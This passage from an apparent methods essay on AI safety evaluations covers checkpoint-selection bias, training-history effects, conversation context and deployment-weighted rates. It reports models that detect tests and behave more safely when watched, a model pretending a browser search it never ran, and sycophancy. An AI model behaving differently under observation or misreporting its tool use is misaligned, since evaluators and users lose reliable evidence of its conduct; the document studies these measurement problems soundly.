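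But the two copies in each pair had also practised different answers. The copies with control over their rewards gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for their partners. When Schulz trained other copies to imitate the first group's answers without rewards, they gained most of the advantage.

The second experiment removed this difference. In each of 16 pairs, both copies trained on the same answers, which Schulz had written in advance, and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's followed answers chosen at random. Both copies then received the same training on the new task, which had three options instead of two, required three answers in a row, and used different symbols and a different format. The probability of a correct answer rose 8.7 points more for the copies whose rewards had followed a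 rule (interval 7.7 to 9.5), and these copies again gained more in every pair.

This shows that a model's training history can change how it responds to a later intervention, even when the new task looks quite different. The difference may not show up in test scores beforehand. On two of the four targets in the first experiment, the copies that learned faster started 0.9 and 2.4 points behind their partners but were 12.2 and 9.7 points ahead after four training steps.

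However, the earlier experience in this study was training, and a pretest that leaves the weights unchanged could not have this effect. The result is relevant if a developer rewards a model for its performance on safety tests and later measures how well it responds to a new safety method. The earlier training also affected how fast the model learned more than the level it finally reached, since both groups in the first experiment performed about the same after 16 steps. An evaluator who measured only after four steps would have found a large difference, so testing several checkpoints during the later training is better.

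Other limits make it hard to predict what would happen in a commercial model. Schulz trained only some of each model's weights, on artificial games, and all 16 pairs in the second experiment came from one starting checkpoint. The faster learners in that experiment also began the new task 2.9 points ahead, which may have helped them improve faster. It is also unclear whether the benefit requires rewards that depend on a model's answers, or whether any training that pushes the answers consistently in one direction would produce it.

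### Choosing the checkpoint with the best score

Developers save many checkpoints during training and may release the one that scores best on a test. Even if the questions never enter the training data, the winning score will usually be too high. A short simulation shows why:

1. Create twenty imaginary checkpoints that are equally good, each with a 70% chance of responding safely to any test question.
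2. Draw 200 random responses for each checkpoint and calculate its score.
3. Pick the checkpoint with the highest score.
4. Draw 200 new responses for that checkpoint, as if it were taking a new test.
5. Repeat this many times and average the results.

The highest-scoring of the twenty checkpoints averages about 76% on the original test and 70% on the new one. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 6 points. With five checkpoints, the highest score would be nearly 4 points too high on average, and with a hundred, about 8.

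Real checkpoints from one training run are usually tested on the same questions and give similar answers. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this doesn't change which checkpoint scores highest. If the scores of any two equally good checkpoints have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls by half, to about 3 points.

When some checkpoints really are better than others, choosing the one with the best score will still usually give the laboratory a better model than choosing at random. If the checkpoints' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise is independent, as in the simulation, the winner's score will be about 7 points above the average checkpoint's true rate. The winner's own true rate will be only about 2 points above that average, so its score will overstate its lead by about 5 points.

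Reporting only the checkpoint with the best test score can make useless training look effective. If a laboratory tests one checkpoint from before safety training and reports the best of twenty from afterwards, the reported score may rise from 70% to 76% even if the training did nothing. To avoid this, the laboratory can use one set of questions to choose the checkpoint and another to measure the result. This works only if the laboratory doesn't use the second set to make any choices. If the developers see a disappointing result on the second set, pick a different checkpoint and test again on the same questions, they are using that set to choose as well.

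Choosing between checkpoints by their test results can favour one that detects tests, and retesting with new questions does not correct for this. A checkpoint that refuses more often because it detects that a request comes from a test may score best in the comparison and also do well on a new test in the same style. The evaluator would have to make the new requests look like ordinary use to see that the checkpoint refuses less often outside tests.

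### A four-group plan for training

An evaluator who can train a model can test directly whether test-like data changes the effect of a safety method. The evaluator makes four copies of one checkpoint, then trains two on test-like data and two on the same amount of neutral data. One copy from each pair then gets the safety training, and the other gets an equal amount of ordinary training.

The evaluator also randomly splits the test questions into two forms, puts one in the test-like data, and keeps the other out of all training. The invented figures below are rates of safe responses.

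| Training | Questions in the test-like data | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral data, ordinary training | 60% | 60% |
| Test-like data, ordinary training | 66% | 62% |
| Neutral data, safety training | 74% | 74% |
| Test-like data, safety training | 90% | 80% |

The safety training adds 14 points on both the old and the new questions when the model hasn't been trained on the test-like data. When it has, the safety training adds 24 points on the old questions and 18 on the new ones, so the interaction is 10 points on the old questions and 4 on the new ones. If the laboratory can't keep public tests out of its training data, 18 points is the best of these estimates of how much the method will raise that model's score on questions it hasn't seen. The 24-point figure would overstate the gain by a third.

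The test-like data should match the exposure the evaluator is worried about. Including copies of the questions tests for contamination, while rewarding the model on similar scenarios tests whether it has learned how to behave in tests. If the evaluator mixes the two, they can't tell which one caused an interaction.

All four copies should train for a number of steps fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead chooses checkpoints by score, each group needs the same number of candidates and a separate set of questions for choosing among them.

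The evaluator also needs several training runs per group, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. Suppose scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per group, the interaction would have a standard error of 4 points, even with unlimited test questions. Four runs per group would reduce it to 2 points. The evaluator can start each set of four copies from a different checkpoint, calculate the interaction for each set and treat it as one observation, much as Schulz did with pairs.

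Most laboratories could not afford to train a large model sixteen times, so they would probably run this experiment on small models. The result may not hold for large ones. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's mathematics tests, the extra advantage on contaminated questions grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning but shrank with model size after reinforcement learning.

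## Judging whether a result holds in deployment

An unexposed control shows how much earlier testing changed a result, but it may not resemble a model in deployment. The control starts with no conversation history and an empty memory. In deployment, people return to old conversations, add details and argue with the answers, and an agent's memory fills up with ordinary work.

Some failures rarely appear in a first reply. *FIGS* (2026) tests models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in conversations with five user messages. A judge model quoted the sentence that showed each failure most clearly, and only 6% of those sentences were in the first reply. The true share of early failures may be higher, since the clearest example of a failure isn't always the first. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic answers to medical questions in 7.0% of multi-turn responses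 and 2.5% of single-turn ones, though one of its five models stayed below 1% in both.

### The same message with and without its conversation

In August 2026, a study tested directly what happens when an evaluator replays a user's last message and leaves out the rest. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, took 180 English conversations, 90 from a commercial collection and 90 from PRISM, a public dataset. For each one, GPT-5.4 mini answered the final message three times:

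- with the whole conversation before it
- with nothing before it
- with a summary of the earlier turns, at most 160 words long, which the same model had written without seeing the final message

A different model, GPT-5.5, then read the conversation and compared the three answers, which were labelled at random. It counted a difference as material only if it could change what the user does, for example if the answers recommended different products or one broke a limit the user had set. Differences in wording, tone or detail alone did not count. The table shows how often each shortened version led to an answer materially different from the one given with the full conversation.

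| Source | Share of eligible conversations | Final message alone | Final message with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 28.2% | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| PRISM | 71.8% | 35.4% | 28.0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 44.7% | 30.8% |

The 95% interval for the 44.7% runs from 33.8% to 56.1%. The judge also preferred the answers that had the full conversation, by 0.49 points on a scale from 0 to 4. To check the judge, Tannenbaum had it repeat 48 cases with the labels in a different order. It reached the same decision on the main comparison in 91.7% of them, so the order of the answers mattered little, but no person checked its decisions.

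A more serious problem is that the model gave only one answer in each condition, so chance accounts for some of the 44.7%. This share could be large, because 30.8% of the answers based on a summary differed materially from those based on the full conversation, even though they satisfied the request about as well. The 13.9-point drop from 44.7% to 30.8% (interval 4.9 to 24.1) is better evidence that context matters, because chance affects both figures.

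Tannenbaum also excluded dangerous, medical, legal and financial requests, so the figure says little about safety tests in particular.

*AMEL* recommends putting every item in a fresh context when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. In that study, earlier judgments reversed a model's usual verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. This seems to be the opposite advice, but the two studies address different questions. *AMEL* tests whether a model's verdict on one piece of code changes after it has judged other, unrelated pieces, when the verdict should stay the same. In Tannenbaum's study, the earlier turns are part of the request. If a user names a budget, rejects one laptop and then asks which of the others is better, nobody can answer the last message without the earlier ones.

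An evaluator can follow both pieces of advice by running each test item in a new session that starts with the user's earlier messages. This removes the history left by other test items while keeping the context of the request.

### Weighting each history by how often it occurs

Tannenbaum drew equal numbers of conversations from two collections of unequal size, then weighted the results to match the collections: 0.282 × 68.5% + 0.718 × 35.4% = 44.7%. An evaluator can combine results from different exposure histories in the same way:

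deployment rate = sum over histories of (share of that history in deployment × behaviour rate under that history).

Suppose an evaluator measures how often a model gives an unsafe reply after short, medium and long conversations. These figures are invented.

| History before the reply | Share in deployment | Unsafe replies | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 2% | 1.0 points |
| Medium | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
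| Long | 20% | 9% | 1.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0% |

If fresh sessions behave like short conversations, a test that uses only fresh sessions gives 2%, half the true rate of 4%. If a long test battery has the same effect as a long conversation, testing only at the end of the battery gives 9%, more than twice the true rate. For a product that sends a million replies a day, the first test would give an estimate of 20,000 unsafe replies a day and the second 90,000, when the true number is 40,000. Long conversations account for a fifth of all replies but 45% of the unsafe ones, so they are also a good place to look for improvements.

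With *n* independent runs under each history, the standard error of the total is √[Σ share² × rate × (1 − rate)/*n*]. For 1,000 runs under each history, the standard error is about 0.34 percentage points, which gives an interval from 3.3% to 4.7%. This interval doesn't include uncertainty about the shares. To estimate an intervention's effect in deployment, the evaluator calculates the total with and without the intervention and takes the difference.

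Demographers have used this kind of weighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call their version a *transport formula*. In their example, researchers measure a treatment's effect on each age group in Los Angeles and want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. They can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

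### Finding the shares

The product's own logs are the best source for the shares, because conversation length varies across public datasets and across products. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that exchanges of just two turns, one message and one reply, make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public sets of chatbot conversations, while the median conversation in its own dataset has eight turns. Within a single dataset, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a median of one pair of assistant and user messages for Perplexity and three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

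The shares also have to be in the same unit as the rates. If the rate is the percentage of replies that are unsafe, the evaluator needs the percentage of replies that follow each history, which can be very different from the percentage of conversations. Suppose 90 conversations have one reply each and 10 have 30 replies each. The long conversations make up 10% of all conversations but contain 300 of the 390 replies, or 77%.

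Weighting can't make up for histories that the test never included. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares real customer-service conversations with simulated ones. The real ones had a median of three user messages. About a quarter had only one, and at least 5% had ten or more. The simulated ones had a median of six and a limit of eight, so they could not provide a rate for longer conversations. The simulated users also wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real users.

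### Replaying real conversations

A company that has logs can skip the categories and sample histories directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers picked user messages at random, kept the conversation up to each one, and had a new model write the next reply. Common histories come up more often in a random sample, so the unsafe share of the new replies is already a weighted estimate. After releasing the model, the researchers scored real traffic the same way to check the prediction.

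Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which made that assumption hard to improve on.

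Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment as well as older ones from GPT-5.2's. Changing the source made relatively little difference. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So an evaluator can choose realistic conversations and still get a poor estimate because the tools behave differently in the test than in the product.

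Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, at least for ChatGPT. They did not test whether WildChat can substitute for the histories of agents or other companies' products.

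### What the estimate assumes

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers list threats to external validity but rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying a result to another setting. The weighted estimate depends on several of these assumptions.

First, the rate under each history must be the same in the test as in deployment. It can differ if the histories are grouped by the wrong trait. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of grouping people by language skill when the treatment's effect depends on age. If New Yorkers reach a given skill level at a younger age, results for that level in Los Angeles won't hold in New York. Conversation length may be a similar stand-in for what the conversation contains. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), adding 32,000 tokens of neutral, analytical conversation lowered models' rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points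 on average. Conversations that revealed a matching persona for the user led to more inappropriate agreement than technical ones in 13 of 14 models. An evaluator who filled the long histories with neutral text would therefore miss most of the effect. The evaluator should take histories from real use or group them by content, such as repeated pressure or personal details. For an agent, the groups would be kinds and amounts of stored work.

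Second, the shares must describe the deployment that the evaluator wants to predict, and an intervention can change them. Suppose a new instruction halves the unsafe rate under every history, to 1%, 2% and 4.5%. With the old shares, the total falls from 4.0% to 2.0%. But if the instruction also makes the model ask more questions, conversations will get longer. If that changes the shares to 40%, 30% and 30%, the total is 2.35%. The evaluator needs the shares that occur with the intervention in place, and measuring them may require a small trial release.

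Third, the model must not treat the test histories as tests. If it recognised the long ones and behaved more carefully, the evaluator might measure 3% there instead of 9%, and the total would be 2.8% instead of 4.0%. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This shows that replayed conversations contain few clues that they are tests, but not whether GPT-5.2 would have acted on such clues.

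Finally, the sample must be large enough to include the failures that matter. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Estimating such a rate requires selecting risky histories and then correcting the estimate for that selection.

### Why more questions may not help

Which model looks safer can also depend on the history. Suppose model A has the rates above, 2%, 4% and 9%, and model B has rates of 4%, 4% and 5%. A looks twice as safe in fresh sessions, but B looks much safer in long conversations. With the same deployment shares, the total rates are almost equal, at 4.0% for A and 4.2% for B. Asking ten times as many questions in fresh sessions would measure the 2% and 4% rates more precisely, but it would still give the wrong impression that A is much safer in deployment.

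*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s for educational testing, deals with this problem. It divides the variance of scores among the things that differ between measurements, here the models, the items and the testing conditions, and the interactions between them. A model-by-condition interaction means that the differences between models change with the condition. If an evaluator tests every model with the same *n* items under the same *k* conditions, the reliability of the comparison is

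*G* = *M* / (*M* + *MC*/*k* + *MI*/*n* + *E*/(*kn*)).

*M* is the variance between models, *MC* the model-by-condition interaction, *MI* the model-by-item interaction, and *E* everything left over. A value near 1 means the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between the models, and researchers often aim for 0.8. The *MC* term isn't divided by the number of items, so adding items can't reduce it.

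Suppose the conditions are wordings of the system prompt, and the variances in squared percentage points are *M* = 16, *MC* = 48, *MI* = 400 and *E* = 1,600. One wording and 100 items give *G* = 16/(16 + 48 + 4 + 16) = 0.19. Raising the number of items to 10,000 increases *G* only to 0.25. Eight wordings with 100 items each give a *G* of 0.57 and take 800 runs instead of 10,000.

Noël found an extreme case of this in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), which examined a score that other researchers had used to compare how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use. The score is calculated from a model's internal states, not its answers, using some prompts that announce a test and some that don't. Noël wrote six wordings of each, combined them into 36 pairs, and kept the rest of the text identical. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between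 the score and model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The model-by-prompt interaction was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item interaction. With one prompt pair and one set of items, *G* was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas more prompts could raise it to 0.541. The exact figures are unreliable because they rest on four models and a set of wordings Noël designed. The values differed in two other model families, but the model-by-prompt interaction was again larger than the model-by-item interaction.

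The choice of judge can impose a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that when one language model scores all the answers, adding items doesn't remove that model's bias toward particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, a single current judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of items. When judges compared two answers instead of rating each one, the limit on reliability rose to 0.986. However, whichever answer came first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so the evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders.

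To plan a test, an evaluator can run a small pilot, estimate the variances, and calculate which mix of items, wordings and repeated runs gives the most precise result for a given budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out this calculation, but recommends using it as a diagnostic because the answer depends on which prompts and judges are in the pilot. If the evaluator knows how often each exposure history occurs, it makes more sense to weight the histories by frequency than to average them equally, as one might with wordings.

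### What each pattern of results permits

The table assumes enough independent runs for a useful interval around each rate.

| Result | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|
| A rate from fresh sessions only | How the system responds to an opening message, with no claim about later replies |
| A rate from one long test battery only | How the system behaves during that battery |
| Pretested and untested copies differ by less than a margin set in advance | Earlier testing made no important difference here, though real histories still might |
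| Pretested and untested copies clearly differ | Earlier testing changed the result, so the pretested rate does not apply to new users |
| The interval for the interaction includes both zero and a harmful value | The experiment cannot tell whether the pretest changed the intervention's effect |
| Rates are similar under all realistic histories | One rate for deployment, even if the shares are uncertain |
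| Rates differ between histories and the shares are known | A weighted rate, for those shares |
| Rates differ between histories and the shares are unknown | A range from the lowest rate to the highest, such as 2% to 9% |
| The model recognises the test histories much more often than real ones | How the system behaves when it can detect a test |
| The order of the models changes with the prompt wording | Results for each wording, with no overall ranking |

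Readers can only check such claims if evaluators describe what the system had encountered before each probe. Many evaluators omit even simpler facts. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter reported whether the evaluation had been run more than once. Hidden state can also mislead evaluators. In Anand's own experiment, the service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies. At first it returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated runs, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

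A report on an evaluation should disclose:

- the model version, the test dates, the system prompt and the software around the model. Parikh found that Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies in one coding tool and in all six in another.
- everything that preceded each probe, including the number and order of earlier items, and whether the model or the evaluator wrote the earlier answers
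- what was in memory, files and outside services at the start, how the evaluator reset them, and whether any service reused stored replies
- whether the items were public, whether developers had trained on them or on similar tests, and whether anyone had used them to choose a checkpoint
- whether there was an untested control, and if not, why not
- the number of separate items, prompt wordings and repeated runs, and which of these the analysis treats as independent
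- the rate and interval under each history, as well as any average
- where the deployment shares came from, which period and users they cover, and whether they count conversations or replies
- any evidence on whether the model could tell the test from real use
- who or what scored the answers, and how often a human check disagreed
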